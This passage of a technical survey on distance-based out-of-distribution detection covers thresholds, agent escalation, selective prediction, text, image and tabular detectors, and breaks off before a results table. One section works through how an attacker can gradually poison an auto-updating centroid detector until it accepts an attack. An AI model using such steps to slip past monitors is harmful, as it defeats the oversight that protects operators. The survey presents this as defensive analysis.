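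Jing, Hsu and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches in *Valid Early Detection of Memorization in Diffusion Models*, using an image generator that sometimes copies its training images. Each image took 18 steps to generate, and they aimed for a 5% false-alarm rate per image. Dividing the 5% equally among the steps required at least 359 calibration runs, while calibrating on each run's highest score required only 19. With the two scoring methods they tested, dividing the 5% gave false-alarm rates of 2.1% and 1.7%, well below the target, while calibrating on the highest score gave 4.4% and 5.0%. Both approaches caught more than 99% of the copies, but calibrating on the highest score usually caught them earlier.

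The method has also worked reasonably well for agents. *PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applied it to agents that browse websites, use tools or work in a terminal. It replaced the distance with a score from a network trained to predict failure. The target false alarm rate was 10%, and the average rates ranged from about 7% to 13% across settings.

Longer tasks offer more chances for a high score, so the calibration tasks should have the same mix of lengths as the real ones. One kind of page can also push the threshold too high. If the login page always scores 30 and other pages score about 10, the threshold will be above 30 and the detector will miss a later page that scores 25. Subtracting the typical score for each kind of page before taking the maximum would prevent this. As *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (2024) points out, limiting false alarms doesn't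 guarantee that the detector catches any failures.

### Choosing a response

The best response depends on what it costs and on what an error would cost. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, derive a simple rule for an agent that can either act or hand the decision to a person. It should hand over if its chance of being right is below

1 − (cost of asking / cost of an error)

If an error is four times as bad as asking a person, the agent should act only when it is at least 75% likely to be right. This rule assumes that the person always decides correctly. The operator can estimate the agent's chance of being right from its past error rate at similar distances.

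| Response | Cost | Suitable when |
|---|---|---|
| Only log the alarm | None at first, but any error goes ahead | Errors are cheap and reversible, or the detector is on trial |
| Ask the user | An interruption | The user knows a missing fact, such as the currency of an invoice |
| Call a stronger model | Computing and delay | The stronger model handles such inputs better |
| Abstain and pass the input to a person | Staff time and delay | An error is expensive and a qualified person is available |
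| Stop safely | The unfinished task, and perhaps cleaning up | The next action is dangerous or irreversible |

Logging alarms without acting on them is a sensible start for a new detector, because it shows how many to expect before they interrupt anyone. Stopping an agent in response to an alarm can do damage. For example, an agent that stops between two bank transfers may leave the accounts inconsistent, and a robot holding a glass needs a fallback plan.

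According to *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), an agent should pass an input to an expert when its own expected loss exceeds the expert's expected loss plus the cost of the query. A high distance alone is therefore not enough reason to pass an input on. A stronger model may do no better on an illegible scan, for example, so the agent should ask for a new one. In *ReDAct* (2026), a small model proposes each action, and uncertain steps go to a larger model, whose answer the agent always accepts. This can't help with inputs that both models misread.

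A detector can be worth using even if most of its alarms are false. In the example with 575 alarms, assume that a check costs $1, every unfamiliar input would otherwise cause a $20 error, and the checker always recognizes an unfamiliar input. The checks cost $575 and prevent $1,600 in errors. If each check cost $5, the checks would cost $2,875, more than the errors they prevent.

People don't always notice errors, though, especially after many false alarms. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approved 97% of the agent's requests for permission. In a test with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers blocked about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, while an automatic check blocked 89% overall. The test used permission requests,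 not distance alarms, but a checker who caught only 17% of the errors in the invoice example would prevent about $270 in losses, less than half the cost of the checks.

Leaving the decision to the agent's own judgement is also risky. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight language models and estimated how accurate each had to be before it acted more often than it asked. This threshold was about 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for the smaller GPT-5-nano, while two models usually asked, whatever their accuracy. The operator should therefore set the rule explicitly and test whether the agent follows it.

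### Selective prediction

A system that answers some inputs and abstains on the rest performs selective prediction. *Leveraging Data to Say No* (2026) traces the idea to Chow's 1957 work. Coverage is the share of inputs the system answers, and risk is its average error on those answers. Lowering the distance threshold reduces coverage and should reduce risk if errors become more common with distance.

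Suppose we sort ten inputs from nearest to farthest, and the model is wrong on the sixth, ninth and tenth. If it answers all ten, the risk is 30%. If it answers the nearest eight, coverage is 80% and one answer in eight is wrong, so the risk is 12.5%. If it answers only the nearest five, coverage is 50% and the risk is zero. Plotting risk against coverage for every possible threshold gives the risk-coverage curve.

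The area under the curve summarises it in one number, and lower is better. In this example, the risk averages 9.6% across all ten levels of coverage. A random order would average 30%, and the best possible order, with the three errors last, would average 6.5%. The area therefore depends on the model's accuracy as well as the detector, so two detectors should be compared on the same model. Some systems are trained to abstain in a fixed way and have no threshold to vary. For these, *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) compares the risk of different methods at the same coverage.

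Unlike AUROC, the risk-coverage curve shows whether distance predicts the model's errors, but the operator does not have to rely on distance alone. *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection* (2023) proves that when unfamiliar inputs can occur, the best rejection rule uses a weighted sum of two quantities. One is the expected error if the input is familiar, and the other is how much more likely the input is under the unfamiliar distribution than under the familiar one. An operator can approximate this sum by combining the classifier's confidence with the distance score.

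### Refitting the reference set

The operator has to refit the reference set whenever the encoder changes, because embeddings from two versions of a model are not comparable. The operator also has to refit it when a new kind of input becomes legitimate, such as invoices from a new country, or when the false-alarm rate on checked inputs stays above its target. Any refit changes the scores, so it requires a new threshold.

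The harm from delaying an update to the reference set varies. When Naagarajan and Streif made their agent choose its words more randomly, the AUROC fell from 81.8% to 79.3% with the old reference set and recovered to 81.4% with a new one. Frequent automatic tests for drift also raise false alarms. In *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026), one common test raised false alarms on nearly all of 30 days when each day's batch had fewer than 200 inputs. Correcting for the repeated tests reduced false alarms in other methods but made those methods less sensitive to real drift.

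Checking only the flagged inputs doesn't show what the detector misses. The method in *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback* (2024) therefore has people label every flagged input and a small random share of the accepted ones. If they label 2% of the accepted inputs, each unfamiliar one they find represents about 50 unfamiliar inputs that the detector accepted. The method uses these estimates to adjust the threshold.

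Skipping the labelling and adding every accepted input to the reference set automatically lets an attacker move the centroid, as Kloft and Laskov (2010) show in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*. The attacker sends inputs just inside the threshold, all in the same direction from the centroid, and each one pulls the centroid slightly that way until the detector accepts the real attack.

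Suppose the threshold is at distance 1 and each new input has a weight of 1/100 in the centroid. An attacker can then move the centroid by 0.01 with each input placed at the threshold. To get an attack at distance 3 accepted, the attacker must move the centroid by 2, which takes 200 inputs. An attack at distance 6 takes 500. If the centroid is instead the mean of all inputs received, starting with 100, each new input moves it less than the last, and the two attacks take about 640 and 14,700 inputs. But such a centroid also adapts slowly to legitimate changes. Kloft and Laskov prove that the attacker's progress is strictly limited if the attacker controls a small enough share of the traffic. Limiting the false-alarm rate also helps, because the detector starts to flag ordinary inputs when the centroid moves far from them.

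Automatic updates can fail even without an attacker. Balachandran tested detectors that store the most unfamiliar-looking inputs as examples of what to flag. When unfamiliar inputs were rare and arrived in bursts, more than 90% of the stored examples were familiar, and the AUROC fell by 16.3 percentage points on average. Each wrong example made similar familiar inputs look more unfamiliar, so the detector stored more of them. Detectors that stored familiar-looking inputs lost only 2.6 points. Comparing each candidate for storage with a fixed set of familiar examples stopped this feedback and limited the share of wrong examples to about 11% or less.

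No automatic rule can fully replace labels, because a gradual change in familiar inputs and an influx of unfamiliar ones can produce the same scores. Balachandran proves that if 5% of inputs are unfamiliar and the false-alarm rate must stay at 10% despite drift, a detector without labels can catch at most 69% of the unfamiliar inputs in the worst case. A person should therefore check a sample of the candidates, particularly those near the threshold, before each refit. Before the new version goes into use, the operator should also confirm that it still flags the unfamiliar inputs the old version caught.

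## Text, and images compared with text

A detector needs one embedding per input, but a language model computes a separate vector for each token in a text, so the operator has to reduce these vectors to one before measuring distance. With models such as CLIP, a detector can compare an image with the name of a class instead of with other images.

### From a sentence to one vector

A language model splits a text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and each layer computes one vector per token. The simplest way to combine these vectors into one embedding is to average them. If the last layer gives the vectors h₁ to h_L for a text of L tokens, the embedding is z = (h₁ + h₂ + … + h_L) / L.

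The other common way is to use one token's vector. Most chatbots process text from left to right, so each token's vector depends only on that token and the ones before it, and only the last token's vector can reflect the whole text. The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a method that represents each generated answer by its last token's vector in a middle layer.

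### Requests of an unknown type

Chatbots and voice assistants sort requests into known types, called intents, such as checking a balance or booking a table. The operator computes a centroid for each intent from example requests. If a new request is far from every centroid, it is probably out of scope, and the assistant can ask what the user means instead of carrying out the wrong action.

A new chatbot may have only a handful of examples per intent. Talur, Smirnov and Missault (2023), in *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance*, studied this case with RoBERTa, a language model whose embeddings have 768 features. They fine-tuned it on five examples per intent, 60 in total, and measured the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest centroid. The AUROC was 85.0% when they estimated the covariance matrix from the same 60 examples and 98.9% when they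 estimated it from about 30,000. The network was the same in both cases, so its embeddings already separated in-domain from out-of-domain messages well, and the poor covariance estimate caused the lower score.

A new chatbot doesn't have 30,000 examples. Detection was worse with fewer examples, but shrinking the covariance matrix recovered much of the loss. The table gives the AUROC with five examples per intent, averaged over 20 runs.

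| Collection of requests | Ordinary covariance | Shrunk covariance | Classifier's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROSTD | 85.1% | 94.4% | 92.1% |
| ROSTD, merged into 3 intents | 71.4% | 94.9% | 93.0% |
| SNIPS, 5 known intents | 76.6% | 90.2% | 89.3% |
| CLINC150, 150 intents | 94.3% | 94.8% | 94.1% |

Shrinkage helped most with three intents, where the reference set had 15 examples, and least with CLINC150, where it had 750. The advantage over the classifier's confidence was much smaller, about 0.8 to 2.3 percentage points.

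Out-of-scope requests also become harder to detect as an assistant learns more intents, because more centroids leave less empty space between them. When Talur and colleagues increased the number of known intents from 3 to 20, the distance from an out-of-scope request to the nearest centroid fell by 20%. With all 150 intents of CLINC150, a detector set to catch 95% of out-of-scope requests also flagged 21.9% of in-scope ones.

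### Commands to a spacecraft

*Language-Conditioned Safe Trajectory Generation for Spacecraft Rendezvous* (Takubo, Dwivedi and colleagues, 2025) used the same kind of detector to screen commands to a spacecraft. Its system, SAGES, turns a written command into a flight path near another spacecraft. It handles six behaviours, such as circling the target or flying past it. A neural network proposes a path, and an optimiser adjusts it to satisfy the safety constraints. The network's performance dropped rapidly when the command described a behaviour outside the training data, so the system needs to detect such commands.

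They built the detector as follows.

1. GPT-4o wrote 120 command templates for each behaviour, with gaps for numbers such as the duration of the approach. They used 100 for training and kept 20 for testing.
2. DistilBERT, a small language model that they used without further training, embedded each command, and they averaged its token vectors.
3. They computed a centroid and a covariance matrix for each behaviour. The Ledoit–Wolf method, which calculates the amount of shrinkage from the data, stabilised each matrix.
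4. For a new command, the detector computes the squared Mahalanobis distance to all six centroids. If the smallest is above the operator's threshold, it rejects the command. Otherwise the nearest centroid gives the behaviour.

For the test, they invented two behaviours that the system doesn't support: colliding with the target and grasping it to stop it tumbling. They generated 200 command templates for these and mixed them with 2,000 new commands for the six known behaviours. The detector rejected all 200. It also assigned almost all the legitimate commands to the right behaviour, with slightly more mistakes for one behaviour, a fast flyby.

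The same language model wrote the supported and unsupported commands by the same procedure, so writing style is unlikely to explain the result. But the test was fairly easy, since colliding and grasping are quite unlike any of the six behaviours. A harder test would use a known manoeuvre with a dangerous detail, such as an approach in 0.47 orbits instead of 4.7, because changing one number may have little effect after averaging.

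The test was also less varied than its size suggests. With 20 test templates per behaviour, many of the 2,000 legitimate commands must differ only in their numbers, so the result is weak evidence about false alarms when a human operator writes tersely or misspells a word. Catching all 200 unsupported commands would be consistent with missing about 1.5% of them in the long run, even if all 200 were independent, and they provide less evidence than 200 independent commands would because they describe only two behaviours.

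### Summaries and translations

Earlier work applied averaged embeddings to models that write text. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022) studied models that summarise articles or translate sentences. A model they fine-tuned to summarise BBC news sometimes returned only "All images are copyrighted" when given CNN articles.

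The obvious warning signal for such a model is perplexity, which is higher when the model assigns lower probability to its own output. Perplexity did worse than chance at detecting unfamiliar news articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*, with an AUROC of 42.4%. The model tended to assign higher probability to its summaries of these articles than to its summaries of BBC articles.

Ren and colleagues instead averaged the token vectors of the input and output separately, and measured a Mahalanobis distance for each. They also tried a relative distance, which subtracts the distance to a broad background collection of web pages. It works even with a single centroid, because the background comes from outside the reference set. For inputs, the relative distance raised the AUROC for CNN and *Daily Mail* articles from 65.1% to 82.8%. For outputs, the plain distance already reached 94.4%, perhaps because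 failed summaries look very different from good ones.

These distances seem to depend heavily on genre and vocabulary. The plain input distance had an AUROC of 99.5% for chat conversations, which are very different from news, but 65.1% for news from another publisher. In the translation tests, every method failed on legal texts, and the relative input distance had an AUROC of only 38.9%. Ren and colleagues suggest this may be because the legal texts shared more words with the training data than any other test set did.

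### What averaging can hide

Two texts with very different tokens can have the same average. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which familiar texts have one token near (1, 1) and one near (−1, −1), while unfamiliar texts have one near (−1, 1) and one near (1, −1). Every text averages to about (0, 0), so no distance between averages can separate the two groups.

AP-OOD replaces the plain average with attention pooling, a weighted average that emphasises some tokens. Each token's weight is proportional to exp(β(w · h)), where w is a learned vector, h is the token's embedding and β controls how strongly the weights differ. Suppose w = (1, 1) and β = 1. The familiar tokens have dot products of 2 and −2 with w, so their weights are about 0.98 and 0.02, and the weighted average of the dot products is 1.93. Both unfamiliar tokens have a dot product of 0, so their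 average is 0. The squared difference between the two averages is now about 3.7. The full method learns many such vectors from familiar texts and adds up the squared differences.

Hofmann and colleagues repeated the BBC summarisation test with the same kind of model. The table gives the FPR95 for detectors that use the input's token vectors.

| Unfamiliar texts | Mahalanobis, averaged tokens | Nearest neighbours, averaged tokens | AP-OOD |
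|---|---|---|---|
| CNN and *Daily Mail* | 92.2% | 99.4% | 12.9% |
| Other newspapers | 64.0% | 88.5% | 5.8% |
| Reddit stories | 2.4% | 51.3% | 0.0% |
| Chat conversations | 0.2% | 3.1% | 0.0% |
| Average | 39.7% | 60.6% | 4.7% |

The improvement was greatest for news, where averaging had missed nearly all unfamiliar inputs, but it was smaller for English–French translation. There, AP-OOD had an FPR95 of 70.4%, compared with 77.1% for the best earlier method, so it still accepted most unfamiliar sentences.

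For CNN and *Daily Mail* articles, the plain Mahalanobis distance on outputs had an AUROC of 62.7% in Hofmann and colleagues' study, compared with 94.4% in Ren and colleagues' original study. This may be because Ren and colleagues computed the centroid from human-written summaries, while Hofmann and colleagues say they computed it from the model's own. An operator who copies the method should therefore compare both kinds of reference set.

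### Length and backward rankings

A detector can appear to recognise unfamiliar content when it is only responding to length. Saghir (2026), in *Useful Features, Backward Scores*, tested this on language models with 360 million to 4 billion parameters. One score, which measures how the token vectors spread and drift, had an AUROC of 91.9% for detecting spam among ordinary text messages. Saghir then grouped the messages by length and took equal numbers of spam and ordinary messages from each group. The AUROC fell to 53.0%, barely better than guessing. For jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety rules, the score's AUROC fell from 83.6% to 45.5%.

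Length didn't explain every result. Saghir's main detector computes a Mahalanobis distance from nine features that summarise how a text's representation changes between layers. For spam, its AUROC was 82.8% before matching for length and 84.8% after. Matching discarded about 70% of the spam test data, so the second figure applies only to lengths that spam and ordinary messages share.

The same detector did worse than chance on hateful tweets. After length matching, its AUROC on new examples was 44.4%, which means hateful tweets tended to be closer to the reference set than harmless ones. A simple classifier trained on labelled examples reached 64.4% with the same nine features, so the features did contain useful information.

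The reversal came from the spread of the two groups. A group's average squared distance from the reference centroid is the squared distance of its own centre from that centroid plus its spread, meaning its average squared distance from its own centre. Suppose harmless tweets are centred on the reference centroid with a spread of 9, so their average is 9. If hateful tweets are centred 2 away with a spread of only 1, their average is 2² + 1 = 5, and most of them score lower than the harmless tweets even though their centre is farther away.

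Saghir checked this by moving the hateful tweets' feature points away from their own centre until both groups had the same spread, which raised the AUROC to 54.5%. The same adjustment lowered the AUROC from 74.2% to 63.6% for spam, whose larger spread had helped the detector. The adjustment also requires labels, so an operator can't use it as a general fix. The detector did better than guessing in five of ten other evaluations and the other five were inconclusive, so reversals were not the rule.

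Hateful tweets are a questionable test of unfamiliarity, because they can use the same everyday language as harmless ones. An operator who wants to block hateful messages would do better to train a classifier on labelled examples. The length problem applies more widely, and testing on length-matched texts is an easy way to find it.

### Class names as prototypes for images

CLIP has one encoder for images and another for text, and both produce embeddings with the same number of features. Training brings each image's embedding close to that of its caption, so a sentence such as "this is a photo of a cat" can serve as the prototype of a class, and the detector needs no example images.

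The maximum concept matching score of Ming and colleagues compares an image with all these prototypes. If s_i is the cosine similarity between the image and the prototype of class i, the score is

MCM = the largest value over all classes i of exp(s_i / τ) / [exp(s_1 / τ) + … + exp(s_K / τ)]

K is the number of classes, and the temperature τ is 1 in their experiments. A high MCM value means the image is familiar, so 1 − MCM can be used as the distance score.

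Suppose the known classes are cat, dog and rabbit. A photograph of a cat has similarities of 0.24, 0.15 and 0.14 to these names, and a photograph of a fox has 0.25, 0.24 and 0.23. The highest similarity alone makes the fox look slightly more familiar than the cat. The concept matching scores, about 0.355 for the cat and 0.337 for the fox, correctly rank the cat as more familiar because it matches one name clearly better than the others, while the fox matches all three about equally. Both scores are close to one third, the lowest possible value with three classes, so the threshold has to separate scores that differ only slightly.

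With the 1,000 ImageNet classes as familiar, the average FPR95 over four sources of unfamiliar images was 42.7%. A larger CLIP model reduced it to 38.2%, slightly better than the 40.0% of MOS, a method that requires training on ImageNet. But a different score on the larger CLIP model reached 29.4% after fine-tuning, so avoiding training makes detection less accurate.

The softmax doesn't always help. *Vision Also You Need* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared scores on four specialised image collections, covering birds, cars, food and pets. FPR95 averaged 5.8% with concept matching, which uses the softmax, and 1.6% with the highest raw similarity. The paper's own method uses a multimodal model to generate names of unfamiliar classes, then lowers an image's score if it matches one of them. With 12 generated names per class, its average was 1.4%, so raw similarity achieved most of the gain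 over concept matching without any generated names. This is a reason for an operator with a small set of specialised classes to test raw similarity first.

### The modality gap

CLIP's image and text embeddings occupy two separate regions of the space, a pattern known as the modality gap. Even a correct caption is usually some distance from its image, which is why the similarities in the example are only around 0.25. An unfamiliar image may also be fairly close to a class name because of where it lies in the image region, rather than because it resembles the class.

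The gap also makes it unwise to average image and caption embeddings into one centroid. That centroid would lie in a region with few or no real inputs, like the one between printed and handwritten invoices.

Wang, Riddell and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating the Modality Gap*, added image prototypes to the text prototypes. They averaged the embeddings of each class's training images to get a centroid. Their final score was the mean of two concept matching scores, one computed against these centroids and the other against the class names. With 100 ImageNet classes as the familiar classes, this lowered the average FPR95 from 32.6% to 24.2% without any training.

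The full method, SUPREME, leaves CLIP unchanged. It adds prompts and two maps, all learned from 16 images per class, and a new score that needs no training.

- Learned vectors replace the fixed words "a photo of a" in each text prototype. SUPREME adjusts them using the input image and an estimate of what familiar images have in common.
- One linear map converts image embeddings into the text region, and another converts text embeddings into the image region. Training brings each converted embedding close to its correct class and penalises information lost on the way there and back.
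- The final score averages four concept matching scores, which compare the original and the converted image embedding with both the text and the image prototypes.

With all 1,000 ImageNet classes, SUPREME had an average FPR95 of 20.3%, compared with 42.7% for concept matching. Its FPR95 rose to 27.5% without the adjusted prompts, 28.6% without the maps, and 25.0% with the ordinary concept matching score in place of the four-part one. SUPREME also classified familiar images more accurately than concept matching, at 71.8% compared with 67.0%.

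Wang and colleagues computed SUPREME's image prototypes from the entire ImageNet training set, so the method needs more data than "16 images per class" suggests. Detection became worse when they used fewer images, and an operator who has only class names can't use the method.

### Checking an adapted model against the original

Fine-tuning CLIP on familiar images can make it overconfident about unfamiliar ones. Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Raw Similarity*, address this with MM-Log, which keeps a frozen copy of CLIP's embeddings alongside the adapted ones. For each class, the detector adds four cosine similarities:

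S = z₀ · t₀ + z₀ · t_a + z_a · t₀ + z_a · t_a

Here z is the image embedding and t is the embedding of the class name, both scaled to length one. The subscript 0 marks the frozen version and the subscript a marks the adapted one. Training applies to the sum, and the detector combines the sums for all classes into an energy score.

Suppose a photograph of a cat has similarities of 0.3, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.8 with the class "cat", in the order of the formula. A photograph of a fox that misleads only the adapted model might have 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.8. The last similarity is the same for both, but the similarities add up to 2.3 for the cat and 1.6 for the fox, so the fox looks less familiar.

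With ImageNet as the familiar data, MM-Log averaged an FPR95 of 18.5% on four far OOD collections, compared with 23.4% for the next best method in the study. On three near OOD collections, its FPR95 was 41.3%, compared with 52.7%. Tamang and colleagues also tested which of the four similarities mattered.

| Similarities in the sum | FPR95, far | FPR95, near |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen image with frozen text | 42.6% | 58.8% |
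| Adapted image with adapted text | 45.9% | 65.1% |
| Both of the above | 46.6% | 68.7% |
| Adapted pair, plus adapted image with frozen text | 41.8% | 64.2% |
| Adapted pair, plus frozen image with adapted text | 21.4% | 43.9% |
| All four | 18.5% | 41.3% |

Nearly all the improvement came from comparing the frozen image embedding with the adapted text embedding. Tamang and colleagues explain the method as a check in both directions, but comparing the adapted image with the frozen text added little. They did not test the first comparison on its own, so a simpler detector that uses only that comparison might do almost as well.

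Their comparison doesn't include SUPREME, whose FPR95 on the same four far collections was 20.3%. MM-Log's average had a standard deviation of 4.0 points over three runs, so the difference between the two is too small to show which is better. On NINCO, one of the near collections, MM-Log let through 59.4% of unfamiliar images. Mahalanobis++, which uses only image embeddings, averaged 42.9% there across 44 ImageNet models. Those models had trained on far more labelled images, so this isn't a fair comparison of the methods, but an operator with a good image classifier may not need text prototypes.

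### Abstaining on questions about images

Prototypes can also help a model decide when not to answer an instruction. In *Prototype-Based Selective Prediction for Multimodal Instruction Models*, Soares, Vital Brazil and colleagues tested this on the CLINC150 requests and on MedVQA, a collection of questions about medical images. Their system uses the distance to the prototypes and a margin, without retraining the underlying model. On both collections, it did better than using the highest softmax probability or other embedding-based methods.

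A margin usually means the difference between an input's distances to its nearest and second-nearest prototypes. Suppose one question is at distances 3 and 9 from its two nearest prototypes, and another at 3 and 3.1. A detector that uses only the nearest distance treats them alike, but the second question could belong to either group, so the model is more likely to get it wrong. In the medical test, the nearest prototypes also showed which clinical meanings the model might be confusing, giving a doctor something specific to check.

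## Tabular data

A row of a table is already a list of values, so a detector could measure distance without an embedding. But the columns may have nothing in common. An invoice table might hold an amount in euros, a number of days until payment, a country and a type of goods. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually resemble each other, but *Anomaly Detection Requires Better Representations* (2022) points out that we can't assume such regularity for tables in general.

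### Units, categories and missing values

Distance depends on the units. If the amount is in cents instead of euros, differences in amount count a hundred times as much. The usual remedy is to standardise each column by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. This gives every column equal influence, including useless ones such as an invoice number. Standardisation is also sensitive to extreme values. If 999 invoices are for €1,000 and one is for €1,000,000, the standard deviation is about €31,600, and a new invoice for €10,000 lies only a quarter of a standard deviation from the mean.

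Categories have no distances between them until someone assigns them. Coding France as 1, Germany as 2 and Japan as 3 puts France twice as far from Japan as from Germany, only because the codes follow alphabetical order. Another option is to give each country its own column, with a 1 for the invoice's country and 0 elsewhere. Any two known countries are then √2 (about 1.41) apart. An invoice from a country outside the reference set has 0 in all these columns, which puts it only 1 away from each known country, closer than the known countries are to each other.

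Missing values also distort distances. Filling a gap with the column's mean moves the row towards the centroid and makes it look more familiar, while filling it with a code such as −999 makes every incomplete row look strange. An extra column can record that the value was missing. Researchers often avoid the problem when they test detectors. *Unmasking the Chameleons* (Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and Ciná, 2023) compared detectors on intensive-care records but excluded eICU patients with gaps in the columns it used, so its results are little guide to how detectors handle incomplete records.

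### Raw columns or a learned embedding

An encoder could learn which columns matter, but early attempts brought little benefit. *Anomaly Detection Requires Better Representations* compared nearest neighbours on the original columns with self-supervised methods, which train on tasks made from unlabelled data, and found that the learned features did not improve detection. Mai, Davies and Griffin (2023), in *Understanding the limitations of self-supervised learning for tabular anomaly detection*, found the same on 26 tables. They traced the problem to irrelevant features that the networks added, which can hide a relevant difference when the squared differences are summed. They recovered the lost performance by using only part of the learned space.

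### Foundation models for tables

Newer encoders come from tabular foundation models, which developers train once on many tables and can then use to make predictions for a new table without retraining. *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (Hollmann, Müller and colleagues, 2025) presents the second version of a well-known example, TabPFN. An ordinary classifier adjusts its weights to fit the operator's labelled invoices, but TabPFN keeps its weights fixed and takes those invoices, called the context, as input along with the new invoice. It learned to predict from such a context by training on millions of artificial tables.

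Ye, Liu and Chao (2025), in *A Closer Look at TabPFN v2*, describe how it works.

1. The software first encodes categories as numbers and normalises every column, as *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* (2026) explains.
2. The model turns each value into a vector and adds a random vector that identifies the column. It needs no column names.
3. Each row also gets a label vector. For a context row this represents the known label, and for the new row it is a placeholder.
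4. The layers alternately exchange information between rows and between columns.
5. The model computes the class probabilities from the final vector in the new row's placeholder. A detector can use this vector as the row's embedding.

Step 3 makes centroids easy to get wrong, because the embedding of a context row contains the row's own label and the embedding of a new row does not. Ye and colleagues warn that the two are therefore not comparable. They divide the labelled rows into folds and embed each fold as if its rows were new, with the other folds as context. *TabOmics* (2026), a model for tables of molecular measurements, does this with ten folds. If there are no labels, an operator can give every row the same dummy label, as *Towards Universal Tabular Embeddings* (2026) did. In either case the embeddings depend on the context, so the operator has to recompute the reference set whenever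 the context changes.

### A new seller or a new category

Suppose an online marketplace uses TabPFN to sort listings into categories such as shoes and lamps. One new seller lists shoes, and another lists a boat, a category missing from the context. The detector should accept the shoes, whose correct label is available, and reject the boat. But both listings may look far from the context, because each seller has their own prices, wording and shipping terms.

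Wu, Hao and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *CCD*. They call the seller an entity, meaning any source that many rows share, such as a person, a merchant or a region. Tests usually miss the problem because they split the rows at random, so every seller in the test also has listings in the context. Wu and colleagues count *Realistic Evaluation of TabPFN v2 in Open Environments* (2025) among these tests. It found TabPFN v2 better than the other models at detecting new classes on all four of its tables.

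A grouped split puts all rows from the same entity in either the training set or the test set. *Beyond IID* (2026), a benchmark of 142 tables, uses such splits when the real task involves new entities. On six of its tables with grouped or time-based splits, Wu and colleagues replaced the known-class test rows from familiar entities with known-class rows from new entities. AUROC fell for all eight detectors they tried, by 5.2 percentage points for the least affected and 15.8 for Mahalanobis distance in TabPFN's embedding.

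The model's confidence can even be higher for an unknown class than for known classes from new entities. On a table of recorded gestures, TabPFN's median confidence was 0.98 for known gestures by familiar people, 0.51 for known gestures by new people and 0.76 for the unknown class. A detector that flags low confidence would therefore reject the new people before the unknown class. To illustrate the contrast with distance, Wu and colleagues used a distance on the columns, which detected the unknown class with an AUROC of 86.7%, compared with 17.7% for confidence. However, the distance also flagged new entities.

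Wu and colleagues explain the loss of confidence with a simplified model, in which each context row votes for its own label with a weight that shrinks with distance:

p(y) = (α × π_y + total weight of context rows labelled y) / (α + total weight of all context rows)

Here π_y is the prior probability of class y, and α sets how strongly the prior counts. Suppose there are three equally likely classes and α = 1. If a listing has nine shoe listings nearby, each with weight 1, its probability of being shoes is (1/3 + 9)/10, or about 0.93. If the seller is new and each of the nine has a weight of 0.05, the probability falls to 0.54. As the listing gets farther from all the rows, the probability approaches 1/3, whether the listing shows shoes or a boat.

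This model does not cover every failure. On three tables, TabPFN was more confident about rows farther from the context, and more confident about unknown classes than known ones. Wu and colleagues suggest that the output keeps only the information that helps choose between the known labels, and may lose the features that distinguish the unknown class.

Distance is also sensitive to whether an entity is new. With the context held fixed, 13 of 14 detectors gave new entities higher scores than familiar ones. This lowered AUROC by 7.3 points for nearest neighbours on the columns, and by 15.7 and 20.3 points for the two detectors based on embeddings.

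### Calibrating on simulated newcomers

Wu and colleagues' remedy, context-calibrated detection (CCD), relies on the fact that a seller is new to TabPFN whenever the context contains none of their listings. The operator can therefore make a known seller new to the model by leaving that seller's listings out of the context, without retraining.

1. The operator divides the context into at most five folds, with all rows of an entity in the same fold. For data ordered by time, the folds are five periods.
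2. The operator removes one fold, scores its rows against the remaining context, and repeats this for each fold. These rows are simulated newcomers from known classes. The operator also repeats the procedure with random folds, in which most entities keep some rows in the context, to see how familiar entities score.
3. Each row gets four scores. The first is its average distance to the ten nearest context rows in the standardised columns. The second is the same distance in a smaller space, made of the directions that best separate the known classes. The third is the Mahalanobis distance in TabPFN's embedding, and the fourth is the model's confidence, negated so that a high value means unfamiliar.
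4. The operator converts each score into its percentile among the simulated newcomers, and the percentile into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. A score in the middle of the newcomers becomes 0, and one above 97.5% of them becomes about 2.
5. The operator weights each distance by how evenly it treats newcomers and familiar entities. If S is the chance that a newcomer scores higher than a familiar row, the weight is proportional to 1 − 2|S − ½|. A distance with S = 0.5 gets full weight, and one with S = 0.8 gets 40% as much. The operator adds the weighted distances and rescales the sum so that its standard deviation among newcomers is 1. This gives the combined distance v.
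6. The operator adds the converted confidence u, with a weight a equal to the share of simulated newcomers for which the confidence is still above 0.9:

score = (v + a × u) / (1 + a)

Suppose a boat has a combined distance of 2, but the model misclassifies it as a lamp with high confidence, so u is −0.5. If the model is confident about only 20% of simulated newcomers, a is 0.2 and the score is about 1.6. If it is confident about all of them, a is 1 and the score drops to 0.75. The distance always has at least half of the total weight.

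The calibration in step 4 also helps with setting the threshold. For example, listings from familiar sellers might usually be 1 to 3 away from the context, and those from held-out sellers 4 to 8 away. A threshold set on familiar sellers would flag both a new shoe seller at 6 and a boat at 12, while one set on held-out sellers would flag only the boat. The same reasoning applies to holding out whole customers when setting a conformal threshold. But calibrating a single distance cannot change its AUROC, because the boat ranks above the shoes either way. Calibration improves the ranking only by putting the four scores on a common scale before they are added.

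### Results on NEO-Tab

To test CCD, Wu and colleagues assembled NEO-Tab, 14 tables in which every test row comes from a new entity or a later period. The unknown class is usually the smallest class with at least 30 rows. They compared CCD with 16 other detectors using TabPFN v2, though newer versions exist, including the one in *TabPFN-3.5* (2026). The results table gives the AUROC of seven of the 17 detectors, averaged over the NEO-Tab tables except in the last column.

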